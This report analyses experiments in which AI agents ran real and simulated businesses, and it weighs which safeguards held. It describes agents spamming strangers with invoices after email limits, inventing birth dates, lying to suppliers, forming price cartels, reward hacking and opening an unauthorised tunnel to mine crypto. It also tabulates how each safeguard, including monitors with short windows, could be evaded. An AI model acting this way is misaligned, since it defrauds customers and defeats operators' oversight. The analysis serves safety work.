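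The seven agents' long sleeps probably saved money. At $347.50 a day each, the agents would have cost about $7,300 over the 72 hours, though this is a rough estimate because the models have different prices. An operator therefore can't predict the bill from the length of a run, and needs either a spending limit with the model's provider or software that stops the agent when the bill reaches a set amount.

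An operator could instead make an agent pay for its own tokens. The average agent's tokens cost $400 for 72 hours, so $300 would have lasted 54 hours, and the account would then have limited both kinds of spending. But an agent that must earn money to keep running has a stronger motive to pester people. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes agents from the start-up iLands that emailed the site's writer half a dozen times in two days, offering to do research because they needed to buy more tokens. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes iLands' agents doing useless tasks and then begging for money.

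### Fifteen businesses with rules

Andon Labs held its own contest, Make Me a Million-Bench, three months later on its Pion platform. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, email, Stripe payments, web hosting and a browser, and its agent could create sub-agents to share the work.

The rules Faisal lists banned cold outreach and human help, and required the agents to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

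All 15 businesses lost money. The individual losses that Andon Labs lists add up to $2,742 and match the averages in Faisal's account. The last row of the table gives each model's estimated spending, which is its revenue plus its loss.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $697.91 | $128 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
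| Largest loss by one business | $254 | $503 | $311 |
| Estimated spending, all five businesses | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |

Total revenue was $825.91 from 12 sales. Most of Fable's revenue came from two businesses, one that prepared energy-code reports for builders who needed permits and one that printed funeral programmes on the day they were ordered. The funeral business took in $338 from two orders but lost $503, so it must have spent about $841.

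Astra won by hardly trading. It calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, and sold nothing. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the contest, includes Andon Labs' remark that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. The conclusion was still correct, because a business that spent nothing would have lost nothing and finished ahead of all 15.

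Astra's caution doesn't necessarily mean it was bad at business. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, leads Andon Labs' ranking for the simulated vending test, with an average balance about $4,300 higher than the next model's. An agent scored on profit over 77 hours has little reason to build up a business slowly, and some reason not to start one.

These losses also exclude model costs, which Andon Labs did not publish. At Bottleneck Labs' average of $400 per agent, the models for 15 businesses would have cost $6,000, more than twice the businesses' combined losses. Even Astra's idle businesses would have had some model costs, because the model had to run even when it took no action.

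### Did the agents keep to the rules?

No published account of the contest describes a clear violation, but most of the evidence is indirect.

| Rule | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| No cold outreach | No reported violation; all 12 sales came through Google Ads |
| Easy refunds | No reported refund or dispute |
| Delivery within 24 hours | Astra turned customers away; Neon promised things it did not yet have |
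| Nothing a chatbot could supply | No reported violation |
| No human help | Astra filed 21 requests, and both Astra and Fable passed tasks to people |

The Google Ads figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because sales records wouldn't show unwanted emails that sold nothing. Bottleneck Labs' agents sent 2,797 emails and made no sales. Andon Labs could check for unwanted emails by comparing the people each business wrote to with the people who had written to it first.

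Astra asked for help about once every four hours across its five businesses, which was a small burden. If it was asking for things that only a person could properly do, it was right to ask, and a rule that discouraged it from asking would make the businesses less safe.

Astra refused to accept a website's terms of service on a business's behalf. When a person clicks "I agree" for a company, the company may take on a contract, with duties that don't show up in its bank balance. Astra's refusal in effect required human approval where its operator hadn't. But a business that accepts no terms can hardly use any online service. A person at Andon Labs could have read and accepted the terms of the most useful services before the contest began.

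Astra was less sensible about delivery, interpreting the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Faisal mentions a Santa actor who was available in time. Following an instruction too strictly can also cause failures, although a lost sale does much less harm than an unwanted invoice.

The agents also differed in how honestly they filled in forms. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity", while Neon twice made one up. None of the contest's reported rules mentioned birth dates, so Neon may have broken only the websites' rules. But websites often use birth dates to check that a user is old enough to make a contract, and an agent has no true one to give. It should ask the operator, whose staff can register the account in their own names.

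Faisal describes Neon as the most independent of the three because it completed tasks that the others sent to a person. The invented birth dates suggest that this independence isn't always a strength. An operator that judged the agents only by how rarely they asked for help would have rated Neon the best and Astra the worst.

Neon's promises to customers were a greater risk to the operator. If a customer pays $128 for something the business can't yet supply, a prompt refund under the refund rule limits the loss to the payment and some goodwill. But a refund doesn't help someone who needed the product by a certain day, as a funeral printer's customers would.

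### Were the rules responsible for the difference?

The simplest explanation of the contrast is that Andon Labs banned cold outreach, whereas the short prompt that Bottleneck Labs quotes doesn't mention it. The ban probably helped. It is also broader than a limit on email, since an agent that understood the ban's purpose would see that it covers unsolicited invoices too. In the AI Village, a narrower rule about email had led the agents to turn to GitHub.

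But the two contests differed in almost everything else, including the models. Qwen and Grok, which did the most harm in Bottleneck Labs' trial, did not take part in Andon Labs' contest. OpenAI's models had also changed between the two. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Andon Labs used a later version of Astra, so its caution could have come from its training rather than from the contest's rules.

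The agents in Andon Labs' contest could also find customers legitimately through Google Ads, which brought in every sale. Fable's advertisements led to a purchase on 1.7% of clicks, so its 11 sales would have taken about 650 clicks, whereas Bottleneck Labs' seven agents had 11 genuine visitors in total. In the 24-hour trial, the agent sent its bulk emails after failing to set up advertisements or post on the usual sites. This suggests that an operator may reduce spam by ensuring the agent's advertising account works, regardless of the prompt.

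That explanation doesn't account for why GPT-5.6 Sol sent bulk emails in Bottleneck Labs' first trial but began with only 20 messages in the second, since it had trouble reaching customers in both. With only one run of each, it's unclear whether the new business, the new tools or chance caused the change.

Bottleneck Labs could test the ban on unsolicited outreach by running Qwen again with the same tools, ten times with the ban and ten times without. Simulated email and invoice services could record each message without sending it, so no stranger would be bothered. If Qwen sent invoices in eight of the runs without the ban and one of the runs with it, the ban would account for most of the reduction. Repeating the test with working advertisements would show how much they helped.

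### What the bank accounts didn't limit

Direct losses were small in both contests. Bottleneck Labs' agents lost 17% of their money and Andon Labs' lost 18%. This is only weak evidence that the account limits worked, because few agents came near them. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents had enough money left in total that at most one could have emptied its account, and the largest loss by an Andon Labs business was about half its budget. Neither operator reports a bank declining a payment for lack of funds.

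Even an account that worked perfectly would have limited only the cash term of the exposure formula. Bottleneck Labs was billed separately for the model, and the emails cost almost nothing to send. The invoices were requests for other people's money, so sending them didn't count as spending. If Bottleneck Labs had cut each balance from $300 to $30, Qwen might not have been able to afford Mailjet, but it could still have sent all 50 invoices.

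For a business on Pion, the rules may matter more than the size of the account. Andon Labs hasn't said whether the rules it wrote for its own contest will also apply to outsiders who use Pion. Someone who joins from the waiting list could tell an agent to make as much money as it can, as Bottleneck Labs did. If the ban on cold outreach exists only in the contest's prompt, that agent will have email and Stripe but no rule against sending invoices to strangers.

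## Which safeguards would fail with more capable agents?

As agents become more capable, better judgement should make them harder to fool, but greater skill makes it easier for them to work around a limit on purpose. Reporters fooled Claudius with forged board minutes. Qwen and Grok worked around a limit without being tricked. When they reached the limits on their email, they sent invoices to strangers as another way to send messages.

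### Are newer agents harder to fool?

The shop agents became harder to fool. Claudius accepted a made-up company rule in 2025, and Vendo rejected a forged letter in June 2026. But a newer model isn't always harder to fool than the one before. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did in the same simulated business. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a "membership".

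Andon Labs suspects that memory caused part of Opus 4.8's trouble. At its highest reasoning setting, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its history more than twice as often and presumably lost details each time. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Memory may not explain everything, because Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the agent reads). Anthropic says its additional safeguards closed that gap in practice.

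Opus 4.8 was also more honest than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but found none of the lying or power-seeking it had seen in Opus 4.7. An operator that chose Opus 4.8 for its honesty would therefore have lost more money to fraud.

Even a model that resists almost every trick is at risk from people who keep trying. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes a contest from November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break AI models' defences. Of those messages, 2.8% succeeded. For the most resistant model, the figure was 0.3%. If every message had an independent 0.3% chance of success, someone who sent 140, as Katherine Long did to Claudius, would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.34). The contestants weren't trying to get free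 goods from a shop, so the odds there could be quite different.

### How each safeguard could fail

| Safeguard | What it relies on | What an agent would need for it to fail | Observed or inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash cap | The agent has no other source of money | The ability to earn money or collect it from others | Growth through earnings observed in simulation |
| Missing payment tool | The agent has no other way to pay | The ability to open an account, or to get a person to pay | Inferred |
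| Human approval | The reviewer knows the real situation | Willingness to mislead the reviewer, and the skill to do it well | Clumsy attempts observed, skilful ones inferred |
| AI supervisor | The supervisor keeps to its own judgement | The ability to persuade it | Observed |
| Instruction | The agent understands the rule and obeys it | Willingness to break the rule or find something it doesn't cover | Observed |
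| Short-window monitoring | A few neighbouring messages reveal the problem | Misconduct spread over a longer stretch | Long gaps observed in simulation, deliberate spacing inferred |
| Private notes and reasoning summaries | The agent writes down its real motives | Knowledge that people read them, and willingness to leave things out | Inferred |
| Cancellation afterwards | The operator notices in time and is free to cancel | Speed, or customers with a fair claim | Mostly inferred |

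### Money and computing power

A cash cap becomes looser if the agent makes money. GPT-6 Astra started its simulated year with $500 and ended with an average of $15,515, so it could then have wasted 31 times its starting balance. In a real business, the operator could fix this by moving anything above the original sum into an account the agent can't use. No agent with its own bank account has made a profit so far, so the problem hasn't come up outside simulations.

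An agent without a payment tool might ask a person to pay. Something similar happened in the GutCheck trial, when a forum's founder agreed to post for the agent. Nobody has reported an agent getting around a missing payment tool this way, but doing so would take no technical skill.

Agents can also misuse resources other than money. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* describes an agent called ROME, which researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were training. They found it trying to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that a computer network rewards with digital coins. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected system that lets an outside computer in. The researchers wrote that no prompt had asked for either.

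Cryptocurrency mining turns the operator's computers and electricity into money, so keeping the agent's account empty wouldn't prevent it. The operator would need to limit which outside computers the agent can connect to and how much computing power it can use. In this case, the mining set off internal security alarms, and the researchers tightened the restrictions and changed the training.

The Axios headline makes ROME sound more successful than the article does, which reports an attempt and doesn't mention any coins. Anthropic had warned in its account of Claudius that more intelligent AIs might have reason to acquire resources without human oversight, but it is only an inference that ROME wanted resources. In 2026, agents also went outside their test environments during safety evaluations. Stokel-Walker describes one case in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during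 safety tests*.

### Reviewers, supervisors and rules

The agents of 2025 told clumsy lies, such as the one about the safety inspection. Claude Opus 5.5 lied much more skilfully in the simulation that Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices for months, although that arrangement had lasted only about three weeks.

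A person approving that email would probably have noticed nothing wrong unless they compared it with the earlier invoices, because every price was plausible. In another run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for each soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the false price.

These lies were meant for suppliers, and Andon Labs doesn't report Opus 5.5 lying to a reviewer, but it would hardly need new skills to do so. An agent could also avoid review by splitting a large purchase into orders small enough to need no approval, though no account describes this.

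AI supervisors have a different weakness, which is that an agent can argue with them for hours. Claudius persuaded its AI supervisor, Seymour Cash, to make exceptions, apparently without planning to weaken the supervision. An agent that wanted a lenient supervisor could presumably get those exceptions faster.

Even if a supervisor firmly refuses an idea, other agents may still copy it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, and 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

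Agents on Andon Labs' Pion platform can create sub-agents, and a bad idea could spread among them even after a supervisor rejects it. If one sub-agent suggests sending invoices to strangers and the supervisor refuses in a shared channel, all the others will have read the suggestion. The operator could keep rejected ideas out of the shared record. Vaid didn't study businesses, though, so we don't know whether agents would copy a sales trick as readily as a way to pass a test.

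Instructions work to some extent. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three prompts and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that a cheater would automatically fail, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under it, and a prompt against cheating increased cheating in four models.

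The milder prompt told the models not to search the internet for solutions, and their cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test. The AI Village's agents similarly turned to GitHub when AI Digest stopped their unsolicited emails. More capable agents will know of more alternatives, so a rule against one method will probably become less useful. A rule that comes with an explanation of whom it protects could become more useful, provided the agent wants to follow it.

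### What monitors could miss

Opus 5.5 made its false claim about soda prices 13 steps after paying the real price, so a monitor would need to see at least 14 steps at once to notice the contradiction. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to match $2.45 and, two steps later, told a similar lie to another supplier, saying that the wholesaler was already charging $2.45 when the real price was $2.55. A monitor that saw ten steps at a time could have caught Grok's lie but would have missed Opus's.

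Opus 5.5 probably didn't wait on purpose, since it had no reason to think about the monitor's window. An agent that knew how its monitor worked could deliberately wait before misusing what it had learned. Software that compares every price an agent quotes with the prices in its order records would catch both lies, however far apart the messages were.

In 2025 Andon Labs warned that more capable models could hide their motives from their monitors. A year later, models were still writing out a lot of incriminating reasoning. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 ruling out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". In the same run, it reasoned that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

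Andon Labs could still read this, which is good news. But it can count only the motives that models write down, so a model that had learned to hide them would look better behaved than Fable 5. Asking the model about its motives is unlikely to help much. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The daily message that asks Andon Labs' agents to reflect on their actions also depends on honest answers.

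Andon Labs also wrote in 2025 that it might move to less hostile settings if models became aware of their unusual situation. A capable agent whose customers keep trying to trick it could work out that it is in an experiment.

At least one agent has already recognized that it was being tested in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in Vending-Bench and had read the paper about it. It remembered that each product had a price elasticity (how much sales change with price), a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it thought customers' complaints were test questions. It was partly right, because the designers did include suppliers that cheat or close.

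An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects somebody to check, but it may also behave worse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. An agent that mistook a real shop for a simulation could refuse a real person a refund for the same reason. Nobody has reported this in the experiments with real money, but operators now have a good reason to look for it in their agents' reasoning.

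### Protection by incompetence

Some of these experiments ended without serious harm because the agents were bad at their jobs, but this protection can disappear quickly. In the AI Village, agents invented most of the addresses they wrote to in the autumn of 2025, but by Christmas Day one of them could find Rob Pike's real address.

Agents that make few sales can't disappoint many paying customers. In Make Me a Million-Bench, 10 of the 15 businesses made no sales, judging by Andon Labs' figures for each business. Gemini 4 Neon promised things it couldn't yet supply, but it made only one sale, so at most one paying customer could have been affected. If it had made 100 sales, the same habit could have left Andon Labs with 100 refunds to pay.

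Operators would also find it harder to cancel a more competent agent's promises, because those promises would be more believable than an offer to sell a Cybertruck for $1. The agent's mistaken invoices would probably look more convincing too, so people might pay them before the operator could void them.

More capable agents would also avoid some harmful mistakes. An agent with a better memory than Claudius would have given customers the right Venmo account, and a more capable Mona might have sent the police an accurate sketch.

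An operator can test whether it is relying on an agent's incompetence by giving the agent whatever it lacks. For example, the operator could run a copy of the experiment in which the agent has 300 working email addresses and the mail server records emails without delivering them. If the agent sends false claims to all 300 addresses, its inability to find addresses was the only thing protecting people from those claims in the original experiment.

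### Price-fixing in simulated shops

Andon Labs has repeatedly seen capable models form price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. The agents agree to keep prices high instead of undercutting each other. Futurism reports that in an early case involving Claude Opus 4.6, the price of bottled water rose to $3 and the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

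Collusion didn't rise or fall steadily in later models. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations at Andon Labs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two equally collusive models would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

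Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. The higher volume doesn't fully explain the difference, because the share of Fable 5's emails that tried to coordinate was more than twice Opus 4.8's.

Most of the safeguards in these experiments would do little against a cartel. Agents can agree on a price without spending money or using a payment tool. Each price looks ordinary by itself, and a reviewer who cares about profit might welcome the increase. Customers would pay more, and the operator could face legal trouble if the business were real. To prevent this, the operator would have to monitor or block messages between competing agents.

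Agents may also behave well because they fear punishment. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, Andon Labs thought the reason was usually concern about the consequences rather than the ethics. It once considered whether another agent could report it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulation in which agents could complain to management, but every complaint got the same automatic reply, which promised nothing. An agent that behaves well only to avoid punishment has little reason to behave well under those conditions.

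Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided misconduct that was easy to detect rather than misconduct that did the most harm. If so, better monitoring of one kind of misconduct might push agents towards another. But Fable 5 may instead have learned a stronger aversion to fraud in training, and one set of simulations isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

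The cartels are well documented, but only in simulations where the models often knew that no real customer would pay the higher price. The claim that the same models would fix prices in a real market is an inference.

### Do more capable models behave worse?

Andon Labs says GPT-6 Astra, the highest earner in the vending simulation, never lied, while several models that earned less did.

| Model | Average final balance | Price-fixing | Lying to suppliers |
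|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not reported | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six arena games | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No | Yes |

An agent evidently doesn't need to cheat to do well in this simulation. Some behaviour with real money is also encouraging. Astra asked for help in Make Me a Million-Bench, and Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. More capable models may be better at recognising wrong actions as well as at carrying them out.

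Gray Swan's tracker supports this more hopeful view. It tests for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring without doing the job properly, or crossing a boundary to finish it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

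In the December 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Among Google's newest models, the rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

Capability alone can't explain these differences. Grok 4.7 earned more than Opus 5.5 in the vending simulation but cheated about twelve times as often in Gray Swan's test. How a developer trains a model to behave probably matters a great deal, though the test doesn't show which part of the training matters.

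A low cheating rate in a test also doesn't guarantee honesty in business. Opus 5.5 did fairly well in Gray Swan's test but still invented prices when it negotiated with suppliers. If the test rates applied to ordinary work, an agent that did 100 tasks a day would cheat about once every 30 hours even at Astra's rate of 0.8%, and about 63 times a day at Flash's. Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios that offer a tempting shortcut, so both would probably cheat less often in a real shop.

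These differences make changing the model a safety decision. Andon Labs moved Mona from Gemini to GPT 5.5 within a few months of the café's opening, while the café kept its budget and staff. Such a change could make an agent far more or far less willing to work around its limits. Before putting a new model in charge of a bank account, an operator should test it with the same forged documents, blocked email accounts and tempting shortcuts used on the old one.
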